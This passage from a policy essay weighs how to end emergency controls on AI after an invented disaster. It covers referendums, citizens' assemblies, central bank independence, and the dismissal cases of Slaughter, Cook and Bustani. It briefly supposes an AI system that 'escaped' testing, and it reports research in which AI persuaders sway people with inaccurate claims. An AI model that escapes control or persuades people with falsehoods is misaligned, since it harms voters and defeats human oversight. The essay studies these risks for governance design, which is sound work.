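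When the Second World War ended in 1945, the Swiss parliament reduced the government's emergency powers but left many of them in place. In July 1946 campaigners submitted two popular initiatives, each with more than 55,000 signatures. One would limit parliament's urgent decrees, and the other would abolish the government's full powers and the existing urgent decrees. Rielle (2010), in *Erfolgreiche Initiative setzt den Dringlichkeitskompetenzen des Parlaments Grenzen*, describes how the Federal Council put both aside until 1948, on the grounds that they were not urgent and had little chance of success. Parliament then opposed the first initiative by 110 votes to 13 in one chamber and 19 to 1 in the other. The main national parties, the farmers' association and the trade union federation all recommended a No vote.

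Swiss voters accepted the new article on 11 September 1949 by 280,755 votes to 272,599, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message du Conseil fédéral à l'Assemblée fédérale* (1949). It required every urgent decree to have a time limit. If 30,000 citizens or eight cantons asked for a referendum, the decree would lapse a year after parliament passed it unless the people had approved it by then. Parliament could not renew a decree that lapsed this way. A decree that departed from the constitution would lapse after a year unless both the people and the cantons approved it, even if nobody asked for a vote.

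But the vote did not end the government's wartime powers. Campaigners withdrew the second initiative in 1951 in favour of a compromise, and emergency law lasted until 1952, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy made a comeback after authoritarian rule*. Citizens could demand a vote, but the government controlled the timetable and used it to delay for years. A right to demand a referendum on AI controls would need a fixed deadline for the vote.

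Swissinfo also points out that the campaigners were unlikely champions of democracy, since most belonged to the Ligue Vaudoise, a movement whose founder loathed democracy and had lamented the fall of the Third Reich. Voters could accept the proposal without sharing his views. Similarly, a company that wants the ban lifted for profit could still be right to demand a vote on it.

The Swiss voted on emergency measures again during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Council at first relied partly on emergency law. In September 2020 parliament put many of the council's powers into the COVID-19 Act, which it passed as an urgent law. Opponents forced three referendums.

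| Vote | Subject | Yes | Turnout | What the result changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 1949 | Initiative to limit urgent decrees | 50.7% | 42.5% | Urgent decrees need an end date, and voters can refuse to extend them beyond a year |
| 13 June 2021 | COVID-19 Act | 60.2% | 59.7% | The Act stayed in force |
| 28 November 2021 | Amendment of March 2021 | 62.0% | 65.7% | The legal basis for COVID certificates, contact tracing and wider financial aid stayed in force |
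| 18 June 2023 | Extension of parts of the Act | 61.9% | 42.5% | Some powers continued until mid-2024 |

The 2023 vote comes closest to a ruling on whether an emergency was over. Opponents said the pandemic had ended and the law should go, as Swissinfo's *June 18 votes* reports. The Swiss Federal Council replied in *COVID-19 Act* that the virus remained unpredictable and that nobody could rule out dangerous new variants. Six weeks before the vote, the World Health Organization had declared the global emergency over. By then voters were only keeping some powers in reserve and were not living under severe restrictions, so approval placed little burden on them. The project's directors could make the Council's argument about AI indefinitely, since nobody can rule out a dangerous new model either.

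### Would fear decide the result?

Support hardly changed across the three COVID votes. The November 2021 vote took place as infections were rising, according to Medical Xpress' *Swiss vote to approve COVID restrictions as infections rise* (2021), but by June 2023 most people had stopped worrying about the virus. If voters had approved what the government asked for mainly out of fear, support should have been noticeably lower by then. Trust in the government, or settled opinions about the pandemic, would explain the steady result better, although the three questions were not identical.

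Turnout changed much more, falling from 65.7% in November 2021 to 42.5% in 2023. Low turnout may be the greater danger in a long emergency. People outside the AI industry might barely notice the ban after three years, and a government could easily win over a small, uninterested electorate. In 1949, however, voters overruled almost the whole political establishment on a similar turnout. The war had been over for four years, and many voters were angry about how the government had used its powers, whereas an AI monopoly run discreetly might never cause such anger.

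A referendum therefore works best if the holder needs a Yes vote to continue, as under the Swiss rule for urgent decrees. Frightened voters could still extend the controls, but the holder would at least need a new vote for each extension.

### Secret evidence and the missing world electorate

Ordinary people mostly cannot judge the details of technical evidence about AI models, as the holder's supporters would point out. A nurse or a bus driver is unlikely to work out in five weekends whether a test would have caught the system that escaped. But an assembly could take the technical findings from a panel of experts and decide only whether the remaining danger justifies the ban, which is not a technical question. If the experts disagreed, the members would have to decide whom to trust, as jurors do. The Global Assembly suggests they may defer to whoever sounds most authoritative, so they need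 to hear the disagreement from the experts themselves.

Secret evidence is a bigger problem for a referendum than for a citizens' assembly. Organisers might let 100 assembly members see dangerous test results under strict security, but they cannot show those results to fifty million voters. Voters would get a summary, and the holder of emergency control would have a strong incentive to write an alarming one. An independent body could write or check the summary, but voters would still have to trust someone else about the central fact. They are better placed to decide questions that don't depend on secrets, such as how long emergency control may last without new consent, or whether one project should have a monopoly. In 1949 the Swiss voted on a general rule of this kind, not on whether a particular decree was still necessary.

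There is also no world electorate. The fifteen governments could each hold a referendum, but their citizens might profit from the project, and a vote limited to them would leave out the countries under the ban. A worldwide referendum would need a common electoral roll and an honest count in countries that do not hold free elections. China and India together would have more than a third of the votes if every person's vote counted equally, while Iceland would have as much influence as India if every country counted equally. Switzerland partly avoids this choice by requiring constitutional amendments to win a majority of both the people and the cantons, but requiring a majority of both people and countries would make any change much harder to pass. An assembly chosen by lot is more practical because organisers need to find only a few hundred people and can arrange protection for those who live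 under repressive governments.

### How to measure consent

An assembly's vote indicates what people might think if they had time to study the question, while a referendum or survey records what they think now, whether or not they have studied it. The vote is therefore not the same as public consent, such as the "strong public buy-in" that the Superintelligence Statement calls for. The results could easily differ, and if the assembly supported ending the controls but most of the public did not, a government could honestly claim that either result was the will of the people.

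A small assembly can also misrepresent the population by chance. Suppose 55% of the population would want the ban to end after hearing the evidence. A simple random sample of 100 people would still contain a majority against ending it about 13% of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance falls below one in a thousand. Quotas reduce the error somewhat, but a vote of 52 to 48 in an assembly of 100 is still weak evidence of what most of the population would want. Organisers could run several assemblies of 100 in different places, with different facilitators. If eight out of ten separately reached the same answer, that would be stronger evidence than a large majority in a single assembly, where a forceful speaker or a biased facilitator might have swayed everyone.

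The public may not support letting an assembly decide, even if the assembly is fair. In November 2021, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to choose federal judges by lot, with just under 32% in favour (SwissCommunity's *Results of the popular vote on 28 November 2021* (2021)). The comparison is loose, because judges sit for years and an assembly sits for weeks, but the result is a reason not to assume that the public will accept random selection.

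### The holder's power to persuade

All these methods assume that citizens can make up their own minds, but the holder of emergency control over AI may have the most persuasive systems in the world. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first released in June and updated since) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

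The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 and ordinary people by 8.2. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

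Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

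When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid to talk to strangers by text, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about AI policy. These are good reasons not to assume that a project could persuade a whole country of anything.

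Much less persuasion could swing a close vote, however. In 1949 the Swiss initiative would have failed if 4,079 people, or 0.7% of those who cast valid votes, had switched from Yes to No. If a holder's systems talked to millions of people in the last week of a campaign, the effect would only have to last until the vote. The holder might not even have to run a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build AI could decide which positions their models will and won't argue for. If the public used the project's models every day, the project could likewise decide whether those models would argue for ending its monopoly.

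Competing AI systems could argue for the other side, but the ban would keep them weaker than the project's. Founders could forbid the project from campaigning, though this would be difficult to enforce across millions of private conversations. They could also require a second vote six months after the first, so that the effects of a short burst of persuasion would have time to fade. Only a decision to extend the controls should need this second vote, and the controls would lapse if it failed. If a decision to end the controls also needed a second vote, the holder would get two chances to block it.

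An assembly is easier to protect from AI persuasion than an electorate. Its organisers can give both sides equal speaking time, limit the length of written submissions and check factual claims before the members vote. These rules address the volume of claims that seems to have made AI so persuasive in the experiments, although those tested text rather than speech in a room. Members could still ask chatbots about the issue when they went home between sessions. For a decision this important, it would be reasonable to pay them to stay in one place for two weeks and give them human researchers to answer their questions.

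## Appointment, terms of office and removal: lessons from central banks

Citizens chosen by lot serve for only a few weeks, but experts and governments' delegates would serve for years, which gives the holder of emergency control time to appoint friendly members and remove unfriendly ones. Elected governments have a similar temptation to control who runs central banks, which set interest rates and so influence how fast prices rise. Most governments have nonetheless handed decisions on interest rates to people they cannot easily dismiss, and economists have spent decades studying why and how well this works.

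### Why people doubt a promise of low inflation

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the plan that is best today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, the government does better to protect them, and people build because they foresee this.

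Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, applied the idea to inflation. Employers and workers agree on wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper for employers, who hire more people, and the government benefits. In the model the government tries to minimise

loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b measure how much the government dislikes inflation and gains from surprises. The loss is smallest when inflation equals b/a, whatever people expected. If a is 1 and b is 4, that means 4%.

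| People expect | The government chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 16 |

The government would most like to promise zero inflation, be believed, and then choose 4%. But people anticipate this, so they expect 4% and get it, and the inflation benefits nobody. Even if the government honestly keeps its promise, when nobody believed it, wages turn out too high, unemployment rises and the loss is 16. The government would do better to give the decision to someone who gains nothing from surprise inflation.

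A holder of emergency control would have much the same problem. In the invented case, the coalition needs AI companies to stop training and other governments to stay out of the race. It can win their cooperation by promising to end the ban once the danger has passed. Three years later, once the companies have closed their data centres and lost their researchers to the project, the coalition gains by keeping its monopoly. Companies and governments that foresee this may hide their chips or refuse to cooperate from the start. A ruling body with real power would therefore help the coalition on the first day, even if the coalition later regretted it. This is probably the best argument to give a future holder for accepting one.

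Barro and Gordon found that a government can partly do without such help, because it repeats its promise every year. In the example, a surprise gains the government 8 now, but if people then expect 4% the next year, it loses 8 that year. Governments care a little less about next year than about this one, so the threat of that loss isn't quite enough to make a promise of zero inflation credible, though it can support a promise of fairly low inflation. But the coalition would probably have to keep its promise only once, and if it broke that promise, there might be no later round in which anyone could punish it.

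McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that a government that would break a promise about inflation can also break its promise to leave the central bank alone. This is true, but breaking the second promise usually requires changing a law or dismissing someone in public, which gives opponents and courts a chance to react.

Limiting a president's power to appoint directors doesn't always protect a central bank. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, and private stockholders chose the rest. As the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts, President Andrew Jackson disliked a bank he could not control, and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. He easily won re-election, and almost eighty years of financial panics passed before Congress tried again. The directors' independence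 from the president did little to protect the bank, because it needed his signature to survive. The founding agreement of a ruling body should therefore keep it in existence for as long as the controls last, so that the holder of emergency control cannot end it by refusing a renewal.

### Politicians choose the goal

Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with *goal independence* decides what to aim for, such as how much inflation is acceptable. A bank with *instrument independence* decides how to pursue the goal, mainly by setting interest rates. They recommended that elected politicians set the goal and leave the means to the bank.

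Britain has worked this way since 1997. The Treasury sets an inflation target, now 2%, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England votes on interest rates. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can take over the decision, but its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

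If governments fixed the tolerable level of risk in advance, their role would be like the Treasury's and the ruling body's would be like the Bank of England's. But the two roles would be much harder to separate than in monetary policy. Statisticians outside the Bank measure inflation every month, whereas the ruling body would have to estimate the risk of another AI disaster itself. If reasonable estimates ran from 0.5% to 10% and the governments had set the limit at 2%, the ruling would depend on which estimation method the members chose.

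The Treasury's power to overrule the Bank is also worth considering, since a holder that can overrule a decision openly has less need to threaten the members in private. For emergency controls, though, consent from the holder's own parliament would not be enough. The override should need consent from somebody outside the coalition, because otherwise the holder could cancel any ruling it disliked.

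### Whether independence lowers inflation

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for the years 1950–89 on sixteen features, each from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, and a term of less than four years scored 0. A law that let the government dismiss the governor at will scored 0, and one that allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scored 0.83. The governor's appointment, term and dismissal made up only a fifth of the weighted total, while limits on lending to the government made up half.

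Governments may ignore laws that protect a central bank's independence, so "Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" also counts how often the governor changed. Iceland averaged 0.03 changes a year, or one every 33 years. Argentina averaged 0.93, or one about every thirteen months. In rich countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference to inflation, but inflation was higher where governors changed more frequently.

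Governor turnover is a rough measure of central bank independence. A governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades, and Dreher, Sturm and de Haan found in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008) that high inflation can itself lead to a governor's removal. Vuletin and Zhu found in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (2011) that inflation tended to rise when a government replaced a governor early with one of its own allies. The rules for the independent body should therefore cover how a member's successor is chosen as well as how a member is dismissed, because a holder of emergency control who cannot choose the replacement has much less reason to remove anyone.

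The most famous result comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3% a year. New Zealand and Spain, with the least independent, had about 8%. Most of the other countries fell close to a line between these two pairs. Independence had no visible connection with growth or unemployment, so it seemed to lower inflation without harming either.

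However, sixteen averages cannot show what caused what. Later studies followed many more countries over time and reached mixed results. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) covered over a hundred countries and found no general relationship between independence and inflation, only an effect in a minority of countries. *More Effective than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in 118 developing countries, especially the more democratic ones. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) offers a plausible reason for the disagreement. It found that reforms lowered inflation where politicians faced moderate limits on their power, but did little where politicians could ignore the law or where existing limits already restrained them.

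Posen thinks the original correlation is mostly misleading. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), he argued that banks and other financial firms often oppose inflation, and that where they have political influence, they keep inflation low and defend the central bank's independence. Once he allowed for this opposition, legal independence did not help explain inflation. He measured the opposition indirectly, for example by whether the central bank also supervises banks, so the result is open to question. Hayo made a similar argument about the general public in *Inflation Culture, Central Bank Independence and Price Stability* (1998). If people hate inflation, as many Germans did after the hyperinflation of 1923, politicians will keep inflation low and make the central bank independent.

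If Posen is even partly right, a ruling body needs organised supporters who would suffer if the controls were wrongly continued. The obvious candidates are the companies under the ban and the countries outside the coalition. But the ban would weaken them each year, as companies closed and their researchers left, whereas the financial firms that defend a central bank stay rich under low inflation. The ruling body would therefore have the most support at the beginning, when it had the least reason to end the controls.

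### A ruling that nobody can check

A central bank decides on interest rates several times a year, and anyone can compare the results with its published target. If its members set rates to suit the government before an election, higher inflation would probably follow within a couple of years. The governors have reputations to lose, and researchers can count successes and failures in dozens of countries.

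A ruling to end emergency controls may come only once, and nobody may ever find out whether it was right. If the body keeps the controls and nothing terrible happens, the controls may have prevented a disaster, or the danger may already have passed. If it ends them and nothing happens for ten years, the world may have been lucky. If a second disaster followed, the ruling to end them would look foolish, even if the members had correctly estimated the chance of a disaster at 1% and the governments had agreed to accept that risk.

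Members are therefore likely to be blamed only if they end emergency control wrongly. Even those with no money or power at stake would lean towards continuing it, for one of the same reasons as the project's directors. Protecting members from dismissal does not reduce this bias.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a government can offset its bias towards inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The body's founders could similarly reserve some seats for people with a record of opposing concentrated power. But Rogoff also found that such a banker does too little about unemployment when the economy suffers a shock. A member who cared mostly about concentrated power might likewise respond too little to evidence of a new danger. On a body of seven, one or two such seats seem reasonable,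 but four, a majority, would be reckless.

The members could also build a partial track record by publishing forecasts on questions that will soon be resolved, such as whether outside testers will defeat the project's newest safeguards within a month. Someone who forecasts these well may still misjudge a rare catastrophe, but members whose forecasts kept failing would at least have to explain themselves.

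### Who appoints, and for how long

The US president nominates the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and the Senate must confirm them. Requiring the Senate's consent has protected the bank in ways its designers may not have planned. When the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, over the cost of renovating two buildings, a Republican senator threatened to block the president's choice of successor. The department dropped the investigation, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026).

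A stronger safeguard is to have different institutions fill different seats, so that no single one appoints a majority. In Italy, the president, parliament and the highest courts each choose five of the Constitutional Court's fifteen judges. For a seven-member body, the coalition could appoint two members, the countries under the ban two, and an institution outside the dispute, such as an international court, the other three.

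The appointers should not need one another's approval. At the World Trade Organization, governments had to agree unanimously on each judge of the appeals body. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 the body had fewer than the three judges it needed to hear a case. Whoever holds emergency control of AI could disable a ruling body in the same way, without dismissing anyone. Federal Reserve governors stay in office after their terms expire until a successor arrives, so there is less to gain from blocking appointments. A list of replacements agreed on before the emergency would reduce that gain further.

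The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight-year terms that cannot be renewed, so they have no need to please those who appoint them in order to be reappointed. This rule cannot prevent private bargains, though. In 1998, France wanted its own candidate as the bank's first president. The governments chose the Dutchman Wim Duisenberg instead, but only after he had said that he would not serve all eight years. He left in 2003, and the French candidate, Jean-Claude Trichet, took over.

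Members' next jobs matter too. A Federal Reserve governor who leaves early may not work for a bank in the Federal Reserve system for two years. The ban does not apply to governors who complete their term, so it also encourages them to stay. A ruling body's cooling-off rule should have no such exemption. The body could instead encourage members to stay by paying a pension only to those who complete their term.

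Appointers don't always get the decisions they want. President Donald Trump has pressed for lower interest rates and appointed Kevin Warsh to succeed Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026. The Fed's policy committee raised rates under Warsh that September, as The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports. This is some comfort, but the rise followed economic events that everyone could see. A member of the body ruling on emergency control of AI could cite secret evidence to justify a favour to whoever holds that control.

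### The arithmetic of staggered terms

Federal Reserve governors serve fourteen-year terms, one of which ends every two years. A president needs four vacancies to appoint a majority of the seven governors. The first vacancy comes a year after the president takes office, so if nobody leaves early, the fourth comes after seven years, with one year left of a second term. In practice many governors resign early, and presidents appoint a majority sooner.

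With n seats and evenly staggered terms of T years, one seat becomes vacant every T/n years. If n is odd, a single appointer therefore needs T(n + 1)/(2n) years to appoint a majority, which is slightly more than half a term. Adding seats slightly shortens this time. With fourteen-year terms, appointing a majority takes eight years on a seven-seat body and about seven and a half on a fifteen-seat one.

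Staggered terms protect a central bank, which is meant to last for generations. A body that rules on when emergency control of AI should end might exist for only five years, and staggering would then have a quite different effect.

| Length of term (seven seats) | A seat becomes vacant every | New majority after | Founding members left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 2 years | 8 years | 5 |
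| 7 years | 1 year | 4 years | 2 |
| 3.5 years | 6 months | 2 years | 0 |

With fourteen-year terms, the founding members would keep their majority throughout, so the first round of appointments would decide almost everything. If the fifteen governments made those appointments after the disaster, they would have little need to dismiss anyone. Shorter terms would not solve this, because they give more power to whoever fills the vacancies, which during the emergency could well be the same governments.

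Staggered terms would work properly if the founders set up the body long before any emergency, because several successive governments would then have chosen its members by the time one came. The expense would be small compared with the stakes. A more serious drawback is that someone appointed for fourteen years might know little about current AI by the end of the term. Seven-year terms would be a fair compromise for years without an emergency. Once emergency controls began, the members in office could stay until the controls ended, and replacements could come only from the reserve list. Members' pay should not depend on how long the controls lasted.

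### The trade commissioner whom the president could dismiss

These precautions are useless if the holder can dismiss members at will. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law. The statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these, but wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

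Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. Six of the nine US Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. They held that the protection violated the Constitution and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters. In his view, officials who use that power must answer to the president, and they do so only if he can dismiss them.

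Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An agency exercises executive power if it issues binding rules for private parties, decides cases about them or takes them to court. A ruling body that Congress created to decide whether American companies may resume training would probably count as exercising executive power. The president could then dismiss its members, and in an American emergency the president would also be the holder of emergency control. The civilian board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a national AI project would have the same weakness.

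Roberts's argument deserves an answer, because nobody elects the members of a ruling body, and a bad decision could kill people. In ordinary government, the president's power to dismiss officials lets voters hold the president responsible for them. But if those officials rule on whether the president must give up a power, the same arrangement makes them answer to the person they are judging. Voters could still punish a president who abused the power of dismissal, though perhaps only years later and without having seen the secret evidence.

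The founders of an American body would have a few ways around the ruling. The justices did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, so the body's members might still be protected if it were set up as a court. Ordinary federal judges, who have life tenure under the Constitution, could rule on whether written conditions for ending the controls are met. The president also could not remove the members of a treaty body if he had not appointed them, though he could withdraw from the treaty.

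The Congressional Research Service lists some milder substitutes. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the opposition party. These rules make it harder for an agency to act, so their effect on emergency controls depends on what happens when the body does nothing. If the controls continue until the body ends them, a president could keep his powers indefinitely by dismissing enough members to prevent a quorum. The same dismissals would end his powers if the controls lapse unless the body extends them. The supermajority would have to be a share of all seats, including vacant ones. Otherwise, a president could remove the opposition's members and win a unanimous vote from the remaining members of his own party.

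Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. Gorsuch added that Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take the powers back. The Federal Trade Commission kept its authority after losing its independence. The founders of a ruling body can avoid this by writing into the law that the emergency powers lapse if a court strikes down the members' protection from removal.

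### The governor whom he could not

On the same day, the justices voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook in her post as a governor of the Federal Reserve. Her case began on 20 August 2025, when the head of the federal housing agency published a letter accusing her of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the bank, by claiming two homes as her main residence. Within half an hour Trump called for her resignation, and five days later he announced that he had dismissed her. She denied the accusation and sued. Trump had already appointed two of the seven governors and a third seat had just become vacant, so by filling that seat and Cook's he could have appointed a majority.

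The law allows the president to remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that courts could not review his reasons, and that in any case almost any concern about a person's conduct or fitness would count as cause. Cook argued that only poor performance in office or ineligibility counted, and that what she did before her appointment was irrelevant. The Supreme Court rejected both positions. It held that courts may review the reason, that the threshold is substantial, and that much depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Roberts wrote that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, governors would have it in mind whenever they voted.

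Cook won on the narrower point that Trump had not told her the evidence against her or given her a chance to reply before he dismissed her. The justices did not decide whether the mortgage accusations were true or would justify removal. They did hold that judges may keep a governor in office while her case continues. This may be the most important part of the ruling in practice, because Cook was still voting on interest rates more than a year after Trump tried to dismiss her.

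The majority made an exception for the Federal Reserve because it held that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the founding generation's national banks, which presidents did not control. The dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority against Slaughter and dissented in Cook's case, saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. A body that rules on emergency control of AI has no eighteenth-century precedent, so its members would probably be in Slaughter's position.

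Trump quickly tried again to remove Cook. On the day of the decision he promised "appropriate action", according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). In a memorandum of 7 October he set up a committee to advise him on whether there was cause to remove her, and ordered a four-hour closed hearing at the White House. The three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and his appointed head of the federal employment discrimination agency. A month later, both sides asked the judge to pause Cook's lawsuit, Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported.

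On 17 November Cook's lawyer said that she would not attend the White House hearing. He called the committee a façade for a decision that Trump had already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her. By then the White House had moved the hearing to 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

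A right to a hearing protects an official much less if the accuser chooses who hears the case. The justices required only a minimum of process, perhaps entirely on paper, and did not require a neutral judge at this stage. Cook can go back to court if Trump dismisses her again, but the founders of a ruling body should not rely on that. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, and national central bank governors can appeal to the same court. In 2019 it annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. The court did not decide whether he was guilty of the bribery that prosecutors alleged.

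Cook's case also shows how far back an accuser may look. A holder with the world's best AI systems could search every document a member had ever signed, and could find some inconsistency for most people. Founders could have investigators examine candidates before appointment, and then forbid removal for anything that happened before it. The one exception should be a conflict of interest that the member had hidden, such as payments from the project.

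### The removal of José Bustani

No American court can protect the head of an international organisation. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 1997. Its member states unanimously reappointed him in 2000, a year before his first term ended. By early 2002 the US government wanted him removed and accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the US government was considering an invasion.

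The United States first tried to remove Bustani through the organisation's executive council of 41 states. The council voted 17 to 5 against him, with 18 abstentions, but the motion failed because it needed the votes of two thirds of all members, or 28. The United States then called a special conference of all member states, where a motion needs only two thirds of those voting yes or no. On 22 April 2002 the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the countries that took part voted for his removal.

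The treaty had no provision for dismissing a director-general. Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. The judges held that states may not end a fixed-term appointment at their own discretion, because officials would then be open to political pressure. They awarded him damages, including pay for the rest of his term, but did not restore him to office. By then his successor had been in the job for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq four months earlier.

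Under the drafted AI treaty with a fifteen-member council, six votes could loosen the limit on training, and the chief inspector, the director-general, would be no better protected. The council appoints the director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall them by a two-thirds majority. The draft lists no grounds for recall and provides for no hearing. If only ten members were present, seven could dismiss the official whose reports the council relies on.

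| | Dismissed by | In office during the case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| José Bustani, chemical weapons organisation | Member states, April 2002 | No | Unlawful after 15 months; damages, no return |
| Rebecca Slaughter, Federal Trade Commission | President, March 2025 | Only briefly | Lawful after 15 months |
| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | President, August 2025 | Yes | Removal blocked after 10 months; second attempt under way in November 2026 |

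A delay of fifteen months could be as bad for a ruling body as losing the case. If the holder dismissed two members a month before the annual ruling and a tribunal restored them the following year, the body would already have ruled in the holder's favour. A dismissal should therefore take effect only after an outside tribunal has confirmed it, perhaps within thirty days. A member who had taken bribes could still vote in the meantime, so the tribunal should be able to suspend a member at once if the evidence is strong. The next person on the reserve list would then take the seat, so the holder would gain nothing from the accusation.

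## Money

Members whom nobody can dismiss still need salaries, staff, computers and an office. A holder of emergency control that dislikes the body could leave its members in their posts but stop paying for everything else. A less obvious danger is that the body's income, and so what its members and staff earn, could be higher if it rules one way rather than the other.

### A budget that ends with the emergency

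The simplest arrangement is to pay for the ruling body from the same emergency budget as the ban, and to close that budget when the ban ends. But a member who earns $300,000 a year and can serve for up to five years would then lose up to $900,000 in salary if the body ruled after two years that the ban should end.

| Source of pay | Total pay if the ban ends after two years | Total pay if it lasts all five | Gain from continuing |
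|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency budget | $600,000 | $1.5 million | $900,000 |
| Fixed payment for five years | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 0 |

Under the emergency budget, each member would give up $900,000 by finding that the danger had passed. The staff who assess the test results would also lose their jobs, so both staff and members need fixed pay that doesn't depend on when the ban ends. Fixed pay could tempt a lazy member to end the ban early and collect three years' pay without working. The members should therefore spend the remaining years monitoring how companies resume training and ruling on any request to reimpose the ban.

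The UN once had an income that depended on an emergency measure. From 1996 it let Iraq sell oil under supervision while sanctions continued, and kept about 2.2% of the proceeds for its own costs and 0.8% for weapons inspections. Iraq sold roughly $64 billion of oil, so the UN received about $1.4 billion for its costs and $500 million for inspections. There is no good evidence that the money influenced the inspectors, and only the Security Council could lift the sanctions. But anyone who distrusted the inspectors could point out that the oil sales paid for their work. The inspectors' office also had enough money left to stay open until June 2007, more than four years after its last inspection in Iraq. A fixed payment therefore needs an end date, so that leftover money doesn't keep a body open long after its main work has stopped.

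### Dues that states pay late

Most international organisations rely on *assessed contributions*, which member states owe according to a fixed scale. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would fund its AI agency this way. It would adapt the UN's scale, and the Executive Council would set a minimum and a maximum.

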